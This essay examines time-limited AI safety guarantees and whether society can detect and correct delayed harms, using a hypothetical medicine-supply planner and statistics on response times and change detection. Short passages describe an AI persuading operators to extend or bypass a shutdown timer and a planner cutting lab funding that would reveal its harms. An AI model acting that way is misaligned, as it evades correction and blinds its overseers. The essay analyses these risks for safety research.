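# Relying on society to detect and correct delayed harms from AI

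## Time-limited safety guarantees and what they leave to society

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system will not cause certain harms, or that the probability that it will stays below a stated figure. Some proposed guarantees cover only a limited period, but the system's actions can go on doing damage after that period ends. Protection then depends on people, such as doctors who notice an unusual illness, researchers who trace a cause, auditors, regulators, and officials who can order a stop. Proposals often leave this reliance unstated. The value of a time-limited guarantee depends on whether those people can notice a harm and stop it soon enough.

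Imagine an AI system that plans a city's medicine supply. Every day it chooses what to order and how to divide the stock among the hospitals. Its developers have proved that for 30 days no hospital will run out of an essential medicine, except with some small stated probability. In the first week a narrow-spectrum antibiotic (one that kills only a few kinds of bacteria) runs short, and the system fills the gap with a plentiful broad-spectrum one. Nobody goes without treatment, and the guarantee holds for all 30 days. But heavy use of broad-spectrum drugs favours resistant bacteria, and over the following year infections that neither drug cures appear in the city's wards.

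Those 30 days are the guarantee horizon, the period after an AI system acts that its safety guarantee covers. The resistant infections are a delayed harm because an action inside the horizon caused them, but they appeared only after the horizon ended.

### The parts of a guarantee

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a general framework for such proofs, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

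For the medicine planner, the world model would include stock levels, delivery times, how fast patients use each drug and the chance that a factory stops production. The specification might require that no hospital ever run out of a drug on the essential list. A world model lets the developers restrict the consequences of the system's orders, which are what matter to patients. Without one, they could only restrict the system's outputs, for instance by forbidding orders above a certain size.

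A proof about a city will almost always be a proof about probabilities. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, an August 2023 post, Dalrymple (who writes online as davidad) concedes that nobody will have enough information about the world to prove that an unfortunate coincidence cannot cause a catastrophe. He instead expects a guaranteed bound on the probability of catastrophe, which a computer can obtain by stochastic model checking, a method that works through the possible courses of events in a probabilistic model.

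Every such bound holds only relative to the planner's world model. If that model includes warehouses and lorries but no bacteria, the proof about stocks can be correct and still have no bearing on resistance. The framework's formal definition is stricter, since it requires the world model to cover all relevant future effects of the system's actions, but whether a model meets it depends on what counts as relevant. A 30-day model of the medicine supply fails the definition if an infection in month eight counts as relevant, but meets it if only effects within the chosen horizon count, in which case the choice of horizon excludes the later infections.

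All this remains a research programme. Dalrymple has pursued such a programme, Safeguarded AI, as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In a forum comment on his earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, he described it as closer to a research agenda than to engineering that anyone fully knows how to do, and gave it about a 30% chance of working in time.

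### Why designers shorten the horizon

A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* assumes that at each step the world model misdescribes what happens with probability at most ε, whatever happened at earlier steps. The model is then right at all of n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a proof shows that the specification holds over n steps in the model, the specification therefore holds over those steps in reality with at least that probability.

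With ε = 0.001, an error rate that would flatter most models of a city, the bound falls as follows.

| Steps | What this could be for the medicine planner | Bound (1 − ε)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | one plan a day for 30 days | 0.97 |
| 100 | one plan a day for about three months | 0.90 |
| 365 | one plan a day for a year | 0.69 |
| 720 | one plan an hour for 30 days | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | one plan a day for nearly three years | 0.37 |

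The guarantee weakens with each step, so a planner that revises its orders every hour loses as much assurance in one month as a daily planner loses in two years. Longer horizons also place much stricter demands on the model. To keep the bound at 0.99, ε can be at most about 0.0003 over 30 daily steps, and at most about 0.000003 over ten years of daily steps.

These figures are lower bounds. In the last row, the proof alone no longer supports any confidence above 37%, but this does not mean there is a 63% chance of disaster, because many errors in the model do no harm. For example, a delivery might arrive a day late at a hospital that has plenty in stock.

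In another respect, the formula is too optimistic. It gives every step the same limit on error, but when a model leaves out a mechanism, its errors can grow over time. For example, a world model without bacteria makes almost no error in the first month, when antibiotic resistance has barely changed, but makes large errors in the second year. Delayed harms tend to occur when the model is least accurate, and a designer may have no way to find a realistic ε for that period.

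*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests deploying a system for a finite period, after which its operators either verify it again or shut it down, partly because a shorter period makes verification easier. The paper also proposes monitoring the system at run time, so that operators learn when the world no longer matches the model. The Open Agency Architecture had a similar structure. As davidad explained in the comments, the top-level agents would run for a matter of days, and human operators would deliberate about whether to redeploy them. Each top-level agent would delegate most tasks to narrower agents with much tighter limits and decide for itself whether to redeploy those.

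Renewing the guarantee helps when the operators learn something between one period and the next, but it helps less against a harm that builds slowly. Suppose 2% of the city's infections resist treatment when the planner starts work, and that share grows by a tenth each month. The monthly increase stays below one percentage point until the eighteenth month, but after two years the share is close to 20%. The operators can correctly verify the planner 24 times, each time for the next 30 days, and still have no proof about the two years as a whole. Run-time monitoring would not help either if it compares the world with a model that leaves out resistance.

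Designers can partly address delayed harms by setting conditions on the state the system must leave the city in on day 30. The specification could require that the emergency reserve be as large as it was on day 1, or that use of broad-spectrum antibiotics stay under a ceiling. Such conditions let the proof account for some effects after day 30, but only those that depend on quantities someone thought to include.

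### Time limits on the objective

So far the time limit has applied to the proof. Dalrymple's earlier writing applies one to the system's objective as well, and for a different reason. In davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*,

 the limit appears as a hypothesis with a name of its own, the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis. It holds that developers who train a system by reward can put a time bound on what the reward counts, in such a way that even a very capable system avoids lock-in, meaning a state of the world that later generations cannot undo. He was "pretty confident" of it. For the top-level policy he had in mind a bound of "some number of decades", which its founders would choose by weighing the harm from some kinds of lock-in during that time against the time that researchers need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. (In March 2024 he marked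 the draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to his ARIA programme.)

The clearest example of the mechanism is what davidad calls a shutdown timer. He wrote that a system with such a timer has no terms in its reward function that depend on what happens after the timer expires. It therefore gains nothing by persuading its operators to extend the timer or by bypassing it, unless training has given it a goal other than the intended one. He looks to formal verification to rule that out.

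The idea came up again in the forum discussion of the 2024 paper. Collman, in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, argued that a system conservative enough to be safe under a whole range of specifications would probably be paralysed, either doing nothing or keeping the world on some least-harmful path. Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing was the most likely failure, but thought that some valuable tasks escape it, such as having robots install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly altering buildings. As a fail-safe against lock-in, he proposed putting a time bound on the system's utility function, the score by which it ranks outcomes. Collman said he had not thought about this in any detail, but asked whether it would not also discard any assurance that outcomes past the time bound are acceptable.

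A time-limited safety guarantee leaves later harms for society to detect and correct, unless something else provides assurance against them. Suppose an AI plans medicine supplies and its objective counts only the first 30 days. It has no incentive to make itself indispensable in month six, but it also has no incentive to leave the warehouse full on day 30. If emptying the reserve is the easiest way to keep every hospital stocked until then, a plan that empties it scores well, even though nothing in the objective rewards harming people later.

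Designers can set the objective's time limit separately from the proof's horizon. With a 20-year objective, a planner would have reason to consider antibiotic resistance. But with daily steps and ε = 0.001, (1 − ε)ⁿ falls below one in a thousand within 20 years, so the proof would stop providing a useful guarantee long before the objective ended.

### Six premises

For the city to be safe after day 30, then, people have to find the resistance and deal with it. Written out as an argument, the reliance on them needs six premises:

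1. The later harm leaves signs that people can observe.
2. Someone is watching for those signs.
3. Someone identifies the cause.
4. Someone has the means and the authority to act against it.
5. They act within the correction window, which is the time from the start of a harmful process to the point after which nobody can stop or repair it at acceptable cost.
6. The AI system has not weakened any of these conditions.

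If all six hold, harm that starts within the horizon but surfaces later will stay within tolerable limits, and a 30-day proof is enough. This argument is a reconstruction. Dalrymple and his co-authors do not set it out in this form and might reject parts of it. But anyone who treats a system as safe to deploy because of a proof that covers only a month needs some argument like it.

All six premises have to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 53%.

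In the city, resistance leaves signs because resistant bacteria survive in laboratory cultures, provided that doctors send in samples. If the harm were instead slightly worse drugs and a few more deaths among very old patients, it might be impossible to distinguish from chance. Each hospital laboratory tests only its own patients, so the pattern across the city shows only if somebody combines the results. Even then, there are many possible causes, including travellers, farms and doctors' prescribing habits. People are unlikely to suspect the supply plan because they remember it for preventing a shortage.

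The laboratory that works this out cannot change the city's antibiotic order. The supply office can, but the maker of the narrow-spectrum drug may have ended production when the orders stopped. Collman has suggested, in another exchange, that loss of control is best described as a large increase in the resources needed to secure some important property of a system, or as that property becoming impossible to secure. The end of a correction window is similar. A commenter there, faul_sname, replied that the key word in Collman's description of the resources "we" would need to apply is "we", because no group today could ensure that nobody in the world carries out some piece of research. A city at least has a supply office for its antibiotics, but when a harm crosses borders, "society" may not include anyone with the authority to order a correction.

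The last premise is independence, the condition that whatever causes the harm does not also disable those meant to detect or stop it. A planner can break this premise without ill will, but it sounds as if it were about malice, so it is the easiest one to forget. If the list of essential supplies names only drugs, the planner may cut laboratory reagents to pay for them. The laboratories then grow fewer cultures and find less resistance. Meanwhile, the staff who used to plan orders by hand have moved to other jobs. A shutdown timer removes one reason for a system to disable its overseers, but it does not prevent a system from disabling them through spending cuts.

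Dalrymple's own design prevents the verifier from checking the premises about how people will behave. He explained that he wanted the world model to be largely agnostic about human behaviour, because a detailed model of how people respond to language would let someone search for policies that manipulate them. This precaution is sensible, but a model that assumes little about what people do cannot be used to prove that they will notice an outbreak and respond to it. The premises then rest on evidence from outside the proof, and if nobody has gathered any, the guarantee may provide no real assurance.

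Explicit statements that a safety plan relies on society to catch delayed harms are hard to find. The forum post *Safety First*, which presents Dalrymple's plan, comes nearest when it says "We can figure out the rest later." It also quotes him as saying that a system that only avoids catastrophe would give humanity some time and freedom to experiment. In a footnote to his draft, Dalrymple describes a stopgap that forestalls catastrophe while people work out more of the philosophy, and in the comments he grants that something more ambitious will be necessary in the long run. These passages leave the later future to humans, but mostly to researchers who would finish solving alignment. They don't mention the people who would have to detect a delayed harm, such as microbiologists working through a backlog of samples, or discuss how long detection would take.

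### The case for leaving the later future to people

Relying on society can still be reasonable, and the best argument for it starts from the harm a longer guarantee could do. Dalrymple handles ignorance by proving the specification against a whole set of models, so that the bound holds even in the worst of them. Plausible models of a city's medicine use make similar predictions over 30 days but diverge over ten years, because some include a new epidemic, others a supplier's failure, and others resistance to whichever antibiotic the city relied on. Almost any order looks harmful in at least one of these futures, so a planner that must be safe in all of them may order nothing, and patients would then die within days.

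Sceptics made the same point in a forum thread on the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. One asked how anybody who is conservative over a million models would ever do anything. The same sceptic gave the example of computer code with hidden security flaws. If the world model cannot distinguish flawed code from safe code, the only cautious policy is to run no code at all. Likewise, if the medicine planner is conservative and its model cannot distinguish harmful drug substitutions from safe ones, it must reject all of them, including those that save lives.

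A defender of the framework replied in that thread that a useful proof rarely needs a complete model. Engineers prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. One can be nearly certain that an unknown building has a door and a roof without knowing its floor plan. This is plainly true of some properties, and for those designers can extend the time horizon and leave less to society than a flat 30-day limit would. A ceiling on broad-spectrum antibiotics is one example, because checking it for ten years requires little more than a record of orders, though judging whether the ceiling is low enough to prevent resistance still requires knowledge of biology.

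Societies also correct many of their mistakes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of bridges, which fail less often than they once did. Nobody proved in advance that bridges would improve, but engineers learned from the ones that fell down. In an answer in the comments under the draft, davidad credits laws, which draw increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad, with much of the reduction in bad things over human history.

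Bridges are a favourable example, however, because they satisfy nearly every premise without extra effort. A collapse is visible to everyone at once, the wreckage lies where the cause was, an authority can close similar bridges, and one failure does not make the next bridge weaker. The city has none of these advantages with resistant bacteria, which keep multiplying while the laboratories are still counting.

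## How quickly a response must come

Relying on society works only if people act within the correction window. Written as an inequality, the condition is:

detection delay + response delay < correction window

Detection delay is the time from the start of a harmful process until someone able to raise an alarm recognises it. Response delay is the time from that recognition until a measure against the harm takes effect. It consists of attribution (finding the cause), decision (choosing and authorising a measure), mobilisation (getting people, money and supplies into place) and the time the measure then needs to work.

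In the city with the medicine planner, the resistant share of infections came close to 20% after two years. Suppose that at 20% doctors have to stop using the broad-spectrum antibiotic for severe infections, and that the city cannot restore the drug's effectiveness at acceptable cost. The correction window is then about 24 months. Laboratories might need eight months to recognise the trend, and epidemiologists two more to trace it to the supply plan. If the health authority then takes one month to order a change, a manufacturer takes four to restart production of the narrow-spectrum drug, and resistance starts to fall six months later, the total is 21 months. The city succeeds with three months to spare. Because only the total matters, a committee that delayed its decision by three months would use up the whole margin, however good the laboratories were.

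### Process safety time

Engineers who design safety systems for chemical plants and fuel depots use the same condition and call the window process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, follows the international standard IEC 61508-2 and describes the period between a failure in a process or its control system and the resulting hazardous event if the safety function does not act. The safety system should be fast enough to prevent that event even under worst-case conditions.

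British guidance on fuel storage shows how engineers apply this. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, and the fire burned for several days and destroyed most of the site, according to *Buncefield response* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's later guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), works through the example of a tank 20 metres high that takes in up to 20 cubic metres of fuel a minute. The automatic shut-off needs two minutes to stop the flow, including time to close a second valve if the first attempt fails. In that time 40 cubic metres of fuel raise the level by 8 centimetres, so the shut-off has to trigger at least 8 centimetres below the top. An earlier alarm, with a response time of five minutes, sits another 20 centimetres lower.

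The engineers first establish how long people and valves need to respond, then set the alarm to sound early enough to allow that time. For another tank, which has no automatic shut-off, the company in the example timed its staff in emergency exercises and then allowed a conservative ten minutes at every level. People can't do the same for a delayed harm they haven't foreseen, because they don't know the limit they must act before and can't rehearse the response.

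HSE says an operator who responds to an alarm has to observe it, diagnose the problem, plan what to do and act before the process passes the point of no return. Teams that assess a plant often think the right response is obvious and allow little time for it. HSE therefore asks them to consider inexperienced operators and experienced ones who have never seen the alarm. Similarly, when an AI system causes a new kind of harm, even experienced responders are seeing it for the first time.

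The starting point of the clock also matters. Under the standard, the clock starts at the failure. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note on automatic safety functions, instead starts it when the measured quantity reaches the level that triggers the system, because nobody may know when the failure began. The gap between the two is the detection delay. An analyst who subtracts the city's 13-month response from the full 24 months gets a margin of 11 months, but the laboratories have already used eight of those, so the real margin is three. Engineers get confused about this too. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee for a related standard, IEC 61511, said that people often misuse "process safety time" and that the committee was drafting a separate term for the time equipment may take.

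A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden considers this somewhat arbitrary, because the margin allows for equipment slowing down as valves stick and sensors foul, and some systems slow much more than others. A system that uses half the available time when new and slows by 7% a year uses all of it after ten years.

### The arithmetic of growth

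A tank fills at a constant rate, but many harms grow in proportion to their size. Infections do so because each case produces others. If such a harm starts at size H₀ and has a doubling time d, its size after a time t is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

A total delay of t therefore multiplies the harm by 2^(t/d). Let H* be the largest harm that people can still correct. Setting H(t) equal to H* and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the longest tolerable delay:

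t_max = d × log₂(H*/H₀)

An infection that starts with one person and doubles every three days reaches a million cases after about 20 doublings, or 60 days. If a country's health service can control an outbreak of up to a million cases, the country therefore has about 60 days to detect the infection and respond. Being able to handle ten times as many cases would add only about ten days, whereas an infection that doubled every day and a half would cut the time by 30 days.

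| Doubling time | Time from 1 case to 1,000,000 | Extra time if the limit is 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 30 days | 5 days |
| 3 days | 60 days | 10 days |
| 7 days | 140 days | 23 days |
| 30 days | about 600 days | 100 days |

If harm doubles every d days and must stay below a limit H*, and the response takes r days, someone must raise the alarm before the harm exceeds H* / 2^(r/d). With a three-day doubling time and a limit of a million cases, a 30-day response requires an alarm at about 1,000 cases, a 45-day response at about 30, and a 60-day response at the first case.

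A mistake about the doubling time does more damage than a mistake about the limit. If cases double every three days but officials believe they double every six, the officials will think they have 120 days when they have 60. Most early estimates for Covid-19 erred in this direction, putting the doubling time at five to seven days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel et al., 2021) found that it was about three days for unchecked outbreaks in Europe.

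The formula eventually overstates the harm, because growth slows when few people are left to infect. But if H* lies well below the level at which growth slows, the harm will reach H* almost as soon as the formula predicts.

### Four shapes of harm

How much a faster response helps depends on how the harm develops. When harm grows exponentially, responding one doubling time sooner halves it, whatever stage it has reached. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates an outbreak in which the authorities adjust restrictions according to case counts. Cutting the delay in those counts from 14 days to two reduced cumulative cases by 80%, and also reduced the average level of restriction needed by 6.7%.

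Other harms accumulate steadily, like a pollutant that leaks into a lake at a constant rate. If people respond in half the time, half as much harm accumulates. A larger safety margin also helps far more than it does under exponential growth. If the lake can absorb ten times as much pollutant, people have ten times as long to find the leak.

With a sudden threshold, little happens until some quantity passes a critical value, after which feedback within the system carries it into a different state. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, asked what happens if somebody turns the quantity back after it has crossed. They found that a system which reacts slowly can recover from a brief crossing, provided that approximately

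b × R × t² ≤ 16

Here R is how far the quantity exceeds the threshold at its peak, t is how long it stays above the threshold, and b is a constant that depends on how the system behaves near the threshold. Because t is squared, an overshoot four times as large can last only half as long. The result assumes that the quantity rises and falls in a single smooth peak and changes slowly compared with the system's reactions.

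In a simple model, for example, the Indian summer monsoon shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. The reflected fraction is about 0.47 today, and the model's threshold is about 0.53. Exceeding that threshold by 0.02 for 11 of the model's time units did no lasting damage, but exceeding it by 0.03 for 13.3 units ended the monsoon.

Deep overshoots leave even less time than this law implies. According to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024), the law holds only for shallow overshoots. For deeper ones, the permitted time falls more steeply, and at the extreme, doubling the overshoot halves the time. Ritchie and colleagues also found that small random disturbances can tip a system that never reached the threshold. A fast response is therefore most valuable before the threshold. It can still rescue the system for a short while afterwards, but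 it achieves little once the system has settled into its new state.

A dormant cause does no harm until something triggers it, and then it does all its harm at once. The medicine planner could create one by emptying the emergency reserve. The hospitals would notice nothing for months, until a factory stopped production and every ward ran short in the same week. Reacting quickly to the shortage would help only a little, because patients would need the missing drugs that day, so it would be more useful to act earlier, while nothing seemed wrong.

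Fuel depots have the same problem, since a broken sensor may go unnoticed until the tank overflows. HSE therefore wants operators to test overfill protection at regular intervals. If a fault is equally likely to arise at any time, it stays hidden for six months on average with yearly tests and about two weeks with monthly tests. Frequent inspection helps against a dormant cause in the way a fast response helps against a growing harm, but inspectors have to know what to test.

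### Stopping growth

A response can come in time and still be too weak. A harm that doubles every three days grows by about 26% a day, so responders have to remove about 21% of it every day to keep it level, and more than that to end it. If they remove only 10% a day, the harm still doubles every 5.5 days.

Epidemiologists often work out how strong a response must be from the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody takes precautions. If it is 4, a response must prevent 75% of transmission, and if it is 2, 50%. Pellis and colleagues point out that officials can't use this number to work out how soon to act, and consider the growth rate and the delay before detection more informative for that decision.

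Responders may also need time to find out that a measure is too weak. In the first Covid-19 wave, the effect of distancing typically took at least nine days to become visible, and confirmed cases could grow eightfold in that time. If the first measure barely slows growth like that, the problem will be nearly eight times as large when responders try a second.

Limited capacity makes matters worse, because organisations often expand by adding a certain number of staff each week, while the harm grows by a percentage. Suppose responders can clear C cases a day when they start and increase that capacity by a cases a day, every day. The harm H then changes at the rate

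dH/dt = gH − C − at

where g is the growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time. Solving this equation shows that the responders eliminate the harm only if, when they start, it is smaller than

C/g + a/g²

If cases double every three days, and responders can handle 100 cases a day at first and add 10 to that daily capacity each day, they can catch up only if they start before there are about 620 cases. They succeed if they start at 500 cases, but if they start three days later, at 1,000, they never catch up, even if they keep hiring. Doubling the rate of hiring raises the limit to about 807 cases, which helps only slightly more than starting one day earlier. Responders whose capacity grows linearly can therefore contain an exponentially growing harm only if they start while it is small.

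Measures that deal with all cases at once avoid this race. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, offer a comparison. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated defences against Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in 2001. Their reaction time includes detecting the worm, spreading the information and activating the defence. One defence blocks the address of each infected machine, and it works only if the reaction takes less than 20 minutes. With a slower reaction, an infected machine on average finds a new victim before it is blocked, and the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine. The other defence filters traffic by its content, so the first detection is enough to stop all later copies, and the reaction can take up to two hours.

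In the city, treating patients one at a time is like blocking single machines, and changing the antibiotic order is like using the filter. Filtering is much more efficient, but only if it reaches almost everywhere. Moore and colleagues simulated filters at the 100 largest internet providers, which by their count covered 99.7% of the paths between vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as aggressive as Code-Red still infected at least 18% of the machines within a day, even with a reaction time below one second, because it kept spreading along the remaining 0.3% of paths. In the real Code-Red outbreak, people had to repair their own machines, and most took 16 days to remove the flaw that the worm exploited.

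### Several harms and the same responders

So far the responders have faced only one harm. Suppose instead that the team from the earlier example has to handle two unrelated outbreaks, which begin on the same day with 400 cases each and double every three days. Either outbreak alone would be well below the team's limit of 620 cases. If the whole team works on one, it clears that outbreak in about six days. By then the other has grown to 1,600 cases, and the team, although it has also grown, can clear at most about 880. Splitting the team from the start also fails, because the combined 800 cases already exceed the limit.

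Analyzing each harm separately would count the same team twice and make both outbreaks appear to be under control. Harms that occur together can also be harder to detect. HSE warns that an operator may miss an important alarm because other alarms hide it. Similarly, a laboratory busy with one outbreak may leave samples from another in the freezer.

Renewing a short guarantee can keep such a team permanently behind. Each renewal of the medicine planner's 30-day guarantee permits another month of orders, any of which may start a slow harm. If a harm starts in one month out of four, and each harm occupies the city's specialists for six months, they get 18 months of work every year. Their backlog grows even if they would have had plenty of time to deal with any one of the harms alone.

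## Why harms are noticed late

The city needs 21 months to deal with its resistant infections, and the first eight pass before the laboratories recognise the trend. Even careful laboratories can take that long, because the number of resistant infections varies by chance and a high weekly count may not be the start of a trend. If the laboratories raised an alarm after every high count, most of their alarms would be false, but the bacteria keep spreading while the laboratories wait to be certain.

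Statisticians call the study of this choice quickest change detection. An observer receives a series of readings that follow one probability distribution up to an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. After each reading, the observer either declares that a change has happened or waits for the next. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace the field to quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. They write that wanting to detect changes quickly makes observers "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays.

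The usual way to choose a detection rule is to set a tolerable false alarm rate and then look for the rule with the shortest detection delay. The limit is on the rate of false alarms because even a good rule will almost certainly raise one if it runs long enough. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) makes this point about CUSUM, the best-known procedure.

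### The CUSUM procedure

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. It adds up weak evidence over many readings. Suppose the city's laboratories find 40 resistant cultures in an average week, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation) of 8. They want to detect a lasting rise to 48, which is a shift of one standard deviation. Each week they take four steps:

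1. They work out how many standard deviations the count lies above normal. For a count of 52, this is x = (52 − 40)/8 = 1.5.
2. They turn x into a score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the count is after the change than before it. If the counts follow a bell curve and the shift is s standard deviations, the score is s·x − s²/2. With s = 1, a count of 52 scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.
3. They add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero.
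4. They raise the alarm if the total has reached a threshold h.

Here is how this might go if the rise begins in week 1 and the threshold is 5.

| Week | Resistant cultures | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 46 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 56 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 49 | 0.63 | 4.13 |
| 8 | 54 | 1.25 | 5.38 |

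The alarm comes in week 8, although no single week's count was more than two standard deviations above normal. Without the reset in step 3, a long run of weeks with low counts would build up a large negative total, which a new rise would have to cancel before it could trigger the alarm.

Laboratories that judged each week separately would have to ignore every count below about 63 to have only one false alarm in ten years. They would then need 34 weeks on average to detect the rise to 48, while CUSUM needs about nine with the same false alarm rate.

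Gary Lorden, an American statistician, showed in 1971 that observers can hardly improve on this. He judged each rule by its average delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable readings. He proved that, among rules with the same mean time γ between false alarms, CUSUM approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay as γ grows. That delay is roughly log γ divided by the average score per reading after the change. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any false alarm rate.

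The best detection rule can depend on how delay is measured. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) shows that this procedure has the shortest average delay when the real change comes only after many false alarms, as it might in decades of watching for a delayed harm. The procedure adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change, whereas CUSUM uses only the most likely one. With either procedure, detecting a change sooner means accepting more false alarms.

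### The shortest possible delay

For an observer who watches continuously, two formulas describe CUSUM's performance. The shift s is again in standard deviations of a weekly reading, and the results are in weeks:

mean time between false alarms = (2/s²)(e^h − h − 1)

mean detection delay = (2/s²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

*Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis, 2015) gives both formulas, and *Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) obtains them as a special case of a more general result. An observer who checks only once a week needs a slightly lower threshold to keep the same false alarm rate, but the delays barely change.

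The laboratories choose a false alarm rate, solve the first equation for the threshold h, and put h into the second to get the delay. For a shift of 1, allowing one false alarm every ten years (520 weeks) gives a threshold of about 5.6 and a delay of about nine weeks. The table shows the delay for smaller shifts and for other false alarm rates.

| Shift (standard deviations) | One false alarm a year | One in ten years | One in a hundred years |
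|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 0.25 | 20 weeks | 66 weeks | 132 weeks |
| 0.1 | 34 weeks | 170 weeks | 490 weeks |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about a month when the shift is large, but by years when it is small. A shift of 0.1 is hard to detect even for an observer who tolerates a false alarm every year. That observer's alarm comes after 34 weeks on average if something has changed and after 52 weeks if nothing has, so it is only weak evidence of a change.

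The correction window limits how far the city can go to avoid false alarms. After allowing time for the response, the laboratories have 11 months, or about 48 weeks, to detect resistance. If resistance shifts the weekly count by 0.25, laboratories that accept one false alarm in ten years will detect it 18 weeks too late on average. To bring the average delay down to 48 weeks, they have to accept a false alarm roughly every five years. Even then, detection will often take longer than 48 weeks.

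### What makes the delay longer

The delays in the table apply to an observer who knows the normal level and the size of the coming shift, and who faces an abrupt change in a single indicator. None of these conditions is likely to hold for a delayed harm that nobody has foreseen.

If people don't know where a harm will appear, they have to watch many indicators, and each one can raise false alarms. A theorem in *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model* (Hadjiliadis and Poor, 2007) implies that an observer who runs two equally sensitive charts, one for a rise and one for a fall, gets false alarms twice as often as with one chart. A health authority that watches 1,000 independent indicators, each with one false alarm in ten years, gets about two false alarms a week. To get back to one in ten years overall, it has to allow each indicator only one in 10,000 years. The average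 delay in detecting a shift then rises from nine weeks to 23 for a shift of 1, from 66 weeks to 278 for a shift of 0.25, and from 170 weeks to about 26 years for a shift of 0.1.

Combining indicators can shorten this delay. Suppose ten laboratories each see a shift of 0.25, and their chance variations are independent. Their combined counts show a shift of about 0.79, which CUSUM detects in 13 weeks instead of 66. The city therefore gains a lot by pooling the counts when a weak harm appears everywhere at once. Zhang and colleagues show that separate charts can be enough in the worst case, where the change may appear at only one sensor. In their model, each sensor runs its own CUSUM and reports only when it reaches its threshold. As false alarms become rarer, this works almost as well as sending all the data to a central office.

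Most slow harms also build up gradually. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 standard deviation starts to accumulate evidence, on average, only when the real shift exceeds 0.5. If resistance rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week, that takes 25 weeks. Ignoring chance variation, the running total then needs another 22 weeks to reach a threshold of 5, so the alarm comes after about 47 weeks. An abrupt shift of 1 would trigger it within about ten weeks. Chance variation usually brings the alarm forward somewhat. The laboratories could design the chart for a smaller shift, but it would then react more slowly to a large one.

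Background variation determines how large an exponentially growing harm must become before it stands out. Suppose an infection starts with one patient, in a country where the number of people with similar symptoms varies by about 1,000 from week to week. The number of cases has to double ten times to match that variation. If the limit of control is again a million cases, or 20 doublings, half the correction window has passed before the infection is visible in the symptom counts. Tests that detect the pathogen itself, such as wastewater sequencing, are subject to much less background variation.

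Reporting takes time as well. If a laboratory needs a week to grow a culture and the city publishes its counts once a month, a result is about three weeks old, on average, when analysts first see it. The most recent figures are also often incomplete. If a tenth of last week's results are missing, a rise from 40 to 48 looks like a rise from 40 to 43, less than half its true size, until the late results arrive.

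All of this depends on someone having recorded the normal level before the change. The average of n independent weeks has an error of about 1/√n standard deviations, so 16 weeks of records leave an error of 0.25 standard deviations, as large as the shift the laboratories are looking for. Reducing the error to a fifth of that shift takes 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. If the city starts counting only after the planner has changed the antibiotic supply, the raised level looks normal. Similarly, disputes over whether a democracy has declined can stall when the two sides disagree about how to measure its earlier condition.

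### Moving baselines

Even people with a long record may compare the present only with the last few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly people come to treat unusual temperatures as normal. They collected all 2.18 billion Twitter posts tagged with a location in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, and used keywords to identify those about weather. For each county and week, they compared the number of weather posts with the current temperature and those of the previous 15 years. Their model controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

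People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But when cold places had been colder than usual for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer drew extra comment. The researchers estimated from the size of these effects that people judge what weather is normal by what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with the weather two to four years earlier counting most. Extra comment about unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, but that estimate is less precise and became much weaker when the researchers included places with dry heat.

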